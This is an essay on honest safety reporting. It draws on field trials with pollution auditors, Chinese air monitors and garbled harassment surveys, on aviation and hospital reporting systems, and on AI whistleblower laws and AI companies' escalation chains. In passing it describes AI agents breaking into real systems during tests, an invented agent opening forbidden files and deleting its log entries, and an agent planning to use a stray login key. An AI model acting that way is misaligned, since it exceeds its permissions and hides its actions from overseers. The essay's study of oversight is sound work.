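To find out whether staff are afraid, somebody would have to ask them anonymously, preferably more than once, what they think would happen to them if they stopped a test or spoke frankly to an assessor. Counting the concerns they raise would be less reliable. OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues in September, only weeks before the dismissals, so reports might rise just because the new process was easier to use. They might also fall because better monitoring after the breach had left staff with fewer problems to report.

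Other AI companies have published less than OpenAI about the people involved. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also broke into real systems during tests, according to Axios. Comparing them with OpenAI would require knowing who at each company first noticed something odd, whom they told and how long it took before anyone stopped the test. OpenAI looks worst in this evidence partly because it published a timeline and its employees' emails and letter became public.

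## Field trials of ways to obtain honest reports

OpenAI's records show where some warnings stopped, but nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 under different rules to see whether more of them would have got through. Economists have made this kind of comparison outside AI. In India and Bangladesh they randomly gave some people a new way of reporting, and in China they studied what happened when cities switched to a new system on known dates.

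### Auditors whom the polluter pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so he loses a client if he admits a problem. This loss is *A* in the team lead's calculation.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. An honest audit would have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator could strike off auditors who lied, but it thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

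Working with the regulator, the economists took all 473 plants in two regions that had to file these audits and randomly moved about half of them to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid him a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever he found. Engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

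Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, those auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%.

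Unlike China's figures on workplace deaths, these readings cannot reflect honest efforts to stay just under the limit, because the real emissions did not cluster there.

The old-system auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the back-checks found, though a plant has no reason to hide clean air. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. So some of the false readings may have had nothing to do with fear of losing a client.

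Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to call a reading compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives mattered more than their characters.

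About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

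The regulator did not soften any of these penalties. An honest audit was as dangerous for a polluting plant as before, but the plant could no longer punish the auditor for it. A company could similarly keep a strict safety standard and still get honest reports, if the people who suffer from a bad result do not choose or pay the person who reports it.

The new system did less to reduce missing reports. In each year, about 30% of its plants filed no audit, much the same as under the old system.

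### Why the package cannot be taken apart

Duflo and colleagues made four changes at once, so their experiment measured the combined effect but not how much each change contributed. Testing every combination would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few for a clear answer.

Some of the parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee can keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody checks it. Even if somebody does check, he can still gain from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose their auditors.

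There are hints about the effects of two parts of the new system, accuracy-based pay and back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at an old-system plant became more accurate at other old-system plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the same time could explain the results. A company that copied only the back-checks could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

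Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that two years may have been too short for the back-checkers to start colluding with the auditors.

### Air monitors that report straight to Beijing

Local environmental bureaus used to send Chinese cities' air pollution figures to the central government, and nobody checked them on the way. The central government had made cleaner air one of the targets that affected local officials' promotions, and an official could meet it by leaving out the worst hours or writing down a lower number.

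From 2012, China's central government had cities connect their monitors to a network that sent it readings in real time and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations differed. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The switch dates were not random, but each city made the switch on a specific day, and there was no reason to expect actual pollution to rise on that day.

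Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, and were still higher 7 to 12 months later. The economists considered several innocent explanations.

| Innocent explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| New instruments gave higher readings | Cities kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10 |
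| The air got worse | Satellite data and monitors at US consulates in five cities showed no significant jump |
| Cities switched at a convenient time of year | The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that waited for the official deadline |
| New rules required more hours of data | The new rules alone do not produce a jump |

Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. Officials had little to gain from falsifying either, because Beijing judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time. Carelessness or faulty equipment would probably have affected all three pollutants.

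Greenstone and colleagues could examine 74 cities individually and found a statistically significant jump in 33 of them. Poorer cities under-reported more, and so did cities whose air was actually dirtier. The second pattern is only weak evidence that officials feared sanctions for high pollution, because dirty cities would also have shown the biggest jumps if every official had cut the true figure by a third.

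Automation also informed the public. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%, although publicity about pollution increased at the same time.

Some officials responded by tampering with the air that reached the sensor. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton into automated monitors, and two heads of district environmental offices had ordered station staff to falsify data, according to China Economic Review's *China jails seven over false pollution data*. The prison sentences ranged from 15 to 22 months, according to Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). After a later case involving a water truck, the environment ministry admitted that it lacked effective punishments for such interference, according to Li's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

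These cases do not mean that automation failed. Putting cotton in an instrument takes more nerve than changing a number in a table, and an inspector can find the cotton. Greenstone and colleagues also think such tricks were probably less common than routine misreporting. But automation removes only the people between the instrument and the reader, and somebody still controls what the instrument measures.

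### Garment workers and hard garbling

Neither pollution study can separate the effect of fear from the effects of money or ambition. A survey in Bangladesh comes closer to doing so, because the researchers changed little except how safe it was to answer.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, worked with a clothing manufacturer whose leaders wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether their supervisors had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. A worker who said yes risked retaliation if the answer leaked, or if the company acted on it and the supervisor guessed who had complained.

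The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to *hard garbling*, which in this survey meant recording 20% of "no" answers as "yes" and leaving every "yes" unchanged. The interviewer explained this before asking the questions. The method applies the theory that a company hears more when its records do not reveal who complained.

The method loses surprisingly little information about the group. If *t* is the share of workers who say yes and *r* is the share of recorded yeses, then

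*r* = *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*) = 0.2 + 0.8*t*

and therefore

*t* = (*r* − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 workers say yes. Of the 940 who say no, the system records 20%, or 188, as yes, so the file contains 248 yeses, or 24.8%. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that (0.248 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.06, so 6% of workers said yes. But a supervisor who steals the file cannot tell whether a worker recorded as a yes is one of the 60 or one of the 188, who accused no one and make up more than three-quarters of the recorded yeses.

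In an older technique, the respondent adds the noise herself. For example, she rolls a die in private, says yes if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. Frightened people often ignore the die and say no, and once enough of them do this, a yes is incriminating again. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the false yeses appear no matter what people answer.

| Type of harassment | Workers who said yes when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
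|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Garbling raised the share of workers who reported harassment by between four and five percentage points for all three types. The relative increases were far larger for physical and sexual harassment because so few people had reported these graver kinds before. Chatting with workers first to build trust made no significant difference, and neither did leaving out questions about their team and supervisor.

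Garbling doesn't reduce anyone's workload, clarify a rule or offer a reward, so this result is unusually good evidence that fear of exposure had kept people quiet. They may have feared shame as well as the supervisor. Like most of the laboratory volunteers, the workers were reporting on their own experience, not as intermediaries.

The script also told workers that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and some may have responded to that reassurance without understanding how the system worked. To check this, the researchers asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, and did not garble the answers. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say yes, which suggests that they understood which answers were protected. Boudreau and colleagues still think the question is open, and they propose a trial with the same script and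 a system that changes only one answer in a hundred.

The researchers had no equivalent of a back-check, so nobody could confirm that the extra reports were true. An ambitious worker could have used the protection to damage an innocent supervisor. If many did, the protection should have increased reporting more among workers with enough schooling to become supervisors themselves, but the researchers found no consistent pattern like this. Malice is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a second measurement would be much stronger evidence.

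A garbled yes is also too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone. Boudreau and colleagues suggest milder responses, such as training the supervisor or reviewing his conduct more closely. Dismissals would have been impractical in any case, because an estimated 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment. Only 8% of those teams had a second such worker among those surveyed, so a company that waited for two complaints before acting would have missed most of the affected teams.

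This evidence all comes from a single round of questions about harassment. Workers might trust the system less after a year of watching what managers do with the results. A later trial, described in Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, was better suited to testing this because it assigned whole factories at random and surveyed workers repeatedly over 12 months.

### A few hundred specialists and no second instrument

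An AI company could repeat some measurements as easily as the engineering colleges did. In the invented example, where the agent opened forbidden files in 6 of 200 runs, someone independent could run the test another 200 times. Chance alone could easily make the new count 3 or 9, so such a difference would not show that the original tester had lied.

However, a second set of runs would confirm the team lead's statement that the agent "occasionally exceeds permissions", because the count was not what he falsified. Whether deleting a log entry is an attempt to hide something or just untidy programming is a matter of judgement that no instrument can settle. Paying testers for agreeing with a second expert could make their reports less honest by recreating Prendergast's yes-man problem.

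Changing who pays the reporter doesn't require a second instrument, so it should carry over better. A tester could report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch, and a common fund could pay outside assessors. Random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced models, and they will meet the same few companies repeatedly. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one surely would at an AI company.

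Automation suits anything that a computer can count, such as deleted log entries, but people still have to interpret the count. After an automated alert at OpenAI, people still had to judge whether a run should continue. If a company sent test results straight to its executives, staff might also choose easier tests, much as officials in Xi'an put cotton in the air samplers. Greenstone and colleagues could prove that city figures were false because satellites had measured the same air, but nobody has a comparable independent measurement of whether a model is deceptive.

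Hard garbling doesn't require a true reading, but it does require many respondents. Suppose a company asks 300 safety staff whether anyone has pressed them to soften a finding, and 30 say yes. The system changes about 54 of the 270 noes to yes, and the company recovers an estimate of about 10%. Random variation in the number of changed answers would typically move this estimate by about 3 percentage points, which is tolerable. In a team of eight where one person says yes, it would typically move the estimate by about 17 points, making the result nearly useless. Even if everyone in that team said no, there would be an 83% chance of at least one recorded yes.

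The Bangladesh researchers made their estimates more precise by fixing the number of changed answers at two in every ten, but this gives respondents less protection. A supervisor who knows that the system changed exactly two answers in a team of ten and sees three recorded yeses can infer that at least one person accused him.

It is also easier to guess who complained in a small team. In the factory example, a supervisor with no idea who had complained would see a 6% chance that any given worker had, and a leaked yes from that worker would raise the chance to 24%. A team lead who already saw a 50% chance that his only outspoken tester had complained would be 83% sure after seeing a yes beside her name.

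The most useful safety reports would identify the person who made them, however the system garbled the yes-or-no answers. Perhaps only two people know that "the agent deleted its log entry in two runs", and a computer cannot add convincing false incidents to their colleagues' files. A company could therefore use hard garbling to learn how many of its staff feel pressure to soften findings, but not what they found.

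Garbling could also help separate fear from unclear thresholds as causes of underreporting. Protection does not help a tester who is unsure whether 6 runs in 200 are worth reporting, so garbling should raise reports only where people know of a problem and are afraid to mention it. A company could ask half its staff directly and use garbling for the rest. With 150 people in each half, however, a real rise from 5% to 10% would be about the same size as the typical chance error. A clear answer would require well over a thousand people, so several companies would have to run the same survey and pool the results.

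## Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine, and the rules for AI companies

For fifty years, American aviation has used a reporting system that collects detailed accounts of what went wrong, often from people who have to admit their own mistakes.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles away and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet. He noticed that his chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route, but decided it didn't apply. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing everyone on board.

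Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts. The crew reported the mistake to United through a new programme that accepted anonymous reports and promised not to punish anyone. According to the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the airline contacted the Dulles control tower and came to believe that controllers would handle the approach more carefully. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so United warned its own crews but made no recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines.

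The United crew were not too afraid to warn their airline, but the airline did not pass the warning on. It seems to have honestly misjudged how many other pilots would make the mistake. The FAA had also heard from the Air Force and TWA that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach", and had done too little about it. But witnesses told the NTSB that other reports of unsafe conditions never reached the FAA or the airlines because people were afraid of punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system that offered immunity.

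### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started such a programme in May 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly. Pilots and others in aviation still had misgivings about confessing to the agency that could punish them, according to William Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, to take over. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA paid for it and granted the waivers.

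Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, gives no figures for reporting before and after NASA took over, so his account is the main evidence that it mattered to send reports to NASA instead of the FAA. His account is plausible, because an agency that can punish people who report could later break its promise not to. NASA also bars its analysts from having continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

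### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends 400 feet too low. The procedure below combines the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) with NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

1. Within ten days, she sends NASA a form that describes what happened. Her name and contact details are on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA passes it, with her name, to the Justice Department and the FAA. Reports of accidents go to the NTSB, also with names.
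3. Otherwise, an analyst may telephone her to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions, and eventually destroy the original report.
5. Analysts put selected reports in a public database, and send an alert if somebody needs to fix a hazard.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA briefly knows who the reporter is. This lets analysts ask follow-up questions. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

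The FAA may not use her report against her, but it may find out about the descent in another way, for example from radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
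- She can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip is her proof. Reynard calls the ban on using her report "use immunity" and the waiver of penalties "transactional immunity". He thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without the ban. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a controversy over whether reporters needed it, and Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended the programme.

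These rules reverse the team lead's calculation. He loses *A* by admitting the problem, whereas the pilot loses little more than the time it takes to write the report, which protects her if the FAA learns of the violation anyway. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of that, and a suspension would cost her $20,000, filing is worth $400 to her, so she has a reason to report even if she doesn't care about safety. She also has a reason to describe her part in the violation favorably, and the FAA acknowledges that some people may file to reduce their blame.

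ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million. In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, and mechanics sent only 260. The system issued 36 alerts that month.

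### Just culture

An organisation has a *just culture* if it does not punish people for honest mistakes they report, but does punish recklessness and concealment. The FAA's waiver is one version of this rule. In the economists' terms, it lowers *A* but leaves *H*, the penalty for hiding a problem, high.

A general amnesty would lower both. It would also protect a pilot who flew drunk and then filed a report, which would be hard to defend to passengers.

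The rule is harder to apply to a safety review. A pilot who misreads an altimeter has plainly not done it on purpose. The same goes for a tester who sets up a test wrongly, or an on-call engineer who honestly decides that a run can continue. By her own account, it also goes for the OpenAI researcher who opened an executive's email by accident and promptly said so. But the team lead in the invented example chose the words "occasionally exceeds permissions". A just culture would protect him if he thought they were a fair summary, but not if he knew they would mislead. Somebody has to decide which was the case, and staff will trust the rule only if they trust that person.

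### What voluntary reports cannot measure

In 2020 ASRS received 65,656 reports, 39% fewer than in 2019. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop was not evidence that flying had become safer. In most years the reasons for a change are less obvious. When reports to a separate programme of the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell in 2025, the foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and safer flying as possible reasons, according to AIN. It also warned that staff might be taking part less.

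The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to establish trends or estimate how common different kinds of incident are. People may not know about the system, or may not think an event serious enough to report. NASA also does not investigate most reports, and flight recorders show that even experienced pilots often misjudge how far turbulence has made them drop. According to the medical editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety*, Charles Billings, who ran the system, thought that counting incidents was largely a waste of time.

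The reports also cannot prove that ASRS has reduced accidents. Reynard wrote that one cannot "document a non-event", though he thought it reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". According to an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, serious accidents in a very safe industry are so rare that a fall in their number is nearly impossible to tell from luck. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same fifty years.

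There is better evidence that individual reports lead to repairs. In 2023, an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles led the airport to promise a larger painted cross, closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for an area in use. After another alert identified two charts that differed on which direction aircraft should circle while waiting, the FAA arranged a correction. One true report is enough for this purpose, even if many others are missing.

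### Half the harm in hospitals

Medicine copied aviation's enthusiasm for incident reports, which an essay on The Health Care Blog (2009) called a mistake. Aviation reports are mostly about near misses, since crashes become public anyway. Hospitals also need reports to learn about the harm itself, because a patient given the wrong drug may seem to be getting sicker from their illness.

The Inspector General of the US health department has twice measured how much of this harm hospitals record. Inspectors first identified cases of harm among patients of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded them. This provided an independent count of what staff could have reported, which ASRS lacks.

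The first study found that staff had filed no incident report for the vast majority of harmful events, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). TechTarget puts the unreported share at 86%. The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, was published in 2025 but covered patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 harmful events it examined, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

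Hospitals had definitely recorded about 35% of the events, and in a further 16% of cases inspectors could not tell whether the hospital had recorded the event. The fall in the share of missed events from 86% to 49% may exaggerate the improvement, because the later study counted an event as captured if it appeared in any of a hospital's surveillance systems, while the earlier one seems to have looked mainly for incident reports.

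A companion report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals also underreported to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of 94 captured events, and they reported five. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they had captured, and that fewer still led to improvements.

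Fear is probably not the main reason for the first loss. Hospital staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The Inspector General therefore recommended common definitions of harm. The figure does not rule fear out, because a frightened nurse might also say afterwards that an injury was an ordinary complication. In an older survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said that they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though they may have overstated what they would actually do.

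This difference in measurement may partly explain why aviation has a reputation for openness and medicine has one for silence. Nobody has checked a random sample of flights to see what share of mistakes were reported to NASA.

### What California requires

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) advised the state to consider both whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm from AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

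SB 53's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee may disclose information if she reasonably believes the company has broken the Act, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. She may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

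If a whistleblower sues over retaliation and shows that her disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure. This burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company fired someone, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals illustrates.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the disclosure. A report can therefore reach the board without the team lead's consent. But a tester who uses the channel a week before a launch may get her first update three weeks after the launch.

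The tester's job probably qualifies her for protection, but her finding may not. An agent that opened forbidden files in 6 of 200 runs does not obviously endanger 50 lives, so she would have to argue that the deleted log entries were an early sign of something much worse. California's general whistleblower law protects more employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking.

The company must separately report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident on the Act's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and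 shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. The missed warnings of May and June were even less likely to require a report.

### New York, Europe and Congress

| Rule | Deadline for the company's incident report | Staff it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
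| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No special protection |
| European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice and the whistleblower directive | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None | Employees and independent contractors |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred. This short deadline does little to prevent delay inside the company before that point. If an engineer notices something in May and the company's leaders don't classify it as an incident until July, they can still claim to have reported on time. They may even benefit from a slow chain of oversight. The Act leaves the protection of employees to New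 York's general labour law, which also covers individual contractors.

The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties that are easy to confuse. Article 73 covers AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices or recruitment. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the Article 55 reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

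Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and usually to respond in substance within three months. It allows a much wider range of people to report than SB 53 does. However, it protects reports of broken rules, so someone who discovers a danger the rules do not mention is less protected. It would also probably do little to protect a tester working in San Francisco.

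The clearest gap in SB 53 is that it does not protect contractors. AI companies hire outside firms and individuals to test models, and these people may see a problem before any employee does. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would cover contractors, and it would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger, even if the company broke no law.

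Models that a company uses only internally are a gap in the rules mainly in Europe, where the AI Act's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market. California requires a developer's published safety framework to address internal use, as Stelling and colleagues note, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use. But the company writes those summaries, so they come from the top of the same chain of people who softened the tester's finding.

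### What the companies promise

Stelling and colleagues also scored how well each company's safety framework supports people who speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

Anthropic's policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The company also promised to protect reporters from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. It was the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise an employer, in a way that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version while Stelling and colleagues were still writing, so the score may not describe the current text.

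OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a policy for raising concerns but contains no commitment against retaliation. The missing commitment may matter less now that SB 53 forbids retaliation against the employees it covers, but it still matters for everyone else.

A high score doesn't show that staff know about the policy or believe it. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, only about half of the primary care schedulers had completed the training that explained the rules. A company could find out by asking staff, in a short anonymous survey, where they would report a concern about the Responsible Scaling Officer or whoever holds the equivalent post. If most did not know, the 90% score would mean very little.

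### Aviation's design beside California's

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and identifies seven features on which the systems differ. The table compares ASRS and SB 53 on these features. The study excludes whistleblowing, so the last column extends the framework beyond its original scope.

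| Feature | ASRS | SB 53 incident reports | SB 53 internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Some of each |
| Who reports to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Developers and the public, to a state office | Certain employees, to their own company |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Dangers, before or after harm |
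| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers | Voluntary for staff, but the company must provide it |
| Anonymity | Confidential | The developer is known to the state | Anonymous |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Annual anonymised summary, and fines for failing to report | Monthly updates, with quarterly reports to directors |

California's law has no equivalent of ASRS, through which a tester could send a worrying but undramatic finding to an independent body with no power to punish her company. She can tell her employer or accuse it before the Attorney General, which is a far bigger step than mailing a form to NASA.

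Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines that holds companies accountable also discourages them from volunteering information. They suggest that a government may need a separate system for each goal. They add that regulators can also have a reason to avoid hearing about incidents, if many reports would make them look bad.

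Compulsory reporting can still do some good. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that consumers complained about identity theft 10.1% less, on average, where companies had to report data breaches to the state's Attorney General. But the effect of such rules depends on how they define what must be reported. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. An AI company could similarly avoid reporting by deciding that its model's behaviour was not deception, or that a test had been designed to provoke it. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would make it harder to establish later who knew what.

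Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. Rival developers are reluctant to share information about their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. General-purpose models can also cause harm in almost any industry, so the people who see the harm may have no connection with the developer.

Removing names would also work less well for AI tests. If NASA deletes the airline and flight number from a report about a missed altitude, thousands of pilots could have written it. But the details of a report on an AI test would often identify the tester, as with hard garbling, and might also identify the company.

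A railway version of ASRS suggests that copying the design is not enough. NASA runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railways as a neutral third party, much as it runs ASRS for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Railway staff may be no more frightened than pilots, but most work for companies that never joined.

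## Designing the reporting chain for an AI safety review

An AI company could redesign its own reporting chain without waiting for a new law or an independent body like NASA. Nobody has tested a complete redesign at such a company. Field trials in other industries support some of the changes, but others rest on little more than sensible argument.

### One alert in a punitive chain

In an invented example, at 11 p.m., five days before a launch, an automated monitor flags a plan in an agent's written reasoning during a test run. The agent plans to use a login key that "another process left behind". The key may be part of the test, or it may be a real one that would let the agent into other systems.

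The alert goes to one engineer on call. Stopping the run would waste a night of expensive computing, and a colleague who stopped one needlessly in the spring was criticized for it in her appraisal. No rule mentions login keys. He looks into it for twenty minutes without reaching a conclusion, lets the run continue and writes "probably part of the test setup". The next morning his team lead passes this on without the "probably". The company ranks teams by their number of incidents, so the team lead doesn't log one, and the executive who approves the launch sees a green mark.

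Fear changed the engineer's decision, but he still reported what he believed. The misreporting began with the team lead. Nobody at the company found out whether the key was real.

### From the monitor to the people on call

If only one person receives an alert, that person can keep it from going further by deciding it is unimportant. Written rules on what must be escalated make this harder. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. Examples include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls.

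With such a list, the engineer would not have to decide for himself whether a stray login key matters. He would also have less to fear from raising a false alarm, because he could point to the list to justify it. The evidence for listing triggers is indirect but fairly good. Unclear thresholds explain OpenAI's missed warnings better than fear does, and American hospital staff left many injuries unreported because they did not think of them as harm.

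Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the threshold for reporting a problem should be lower than the threshold for stopping work. She draws on expert interviews to suggest safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. With two thresholds, an engineer might have to report any unexplained login key but stop the run only if the agent tried to use one. He could then report early signs of a problem without causing a delay, which would make it easier to be candid.

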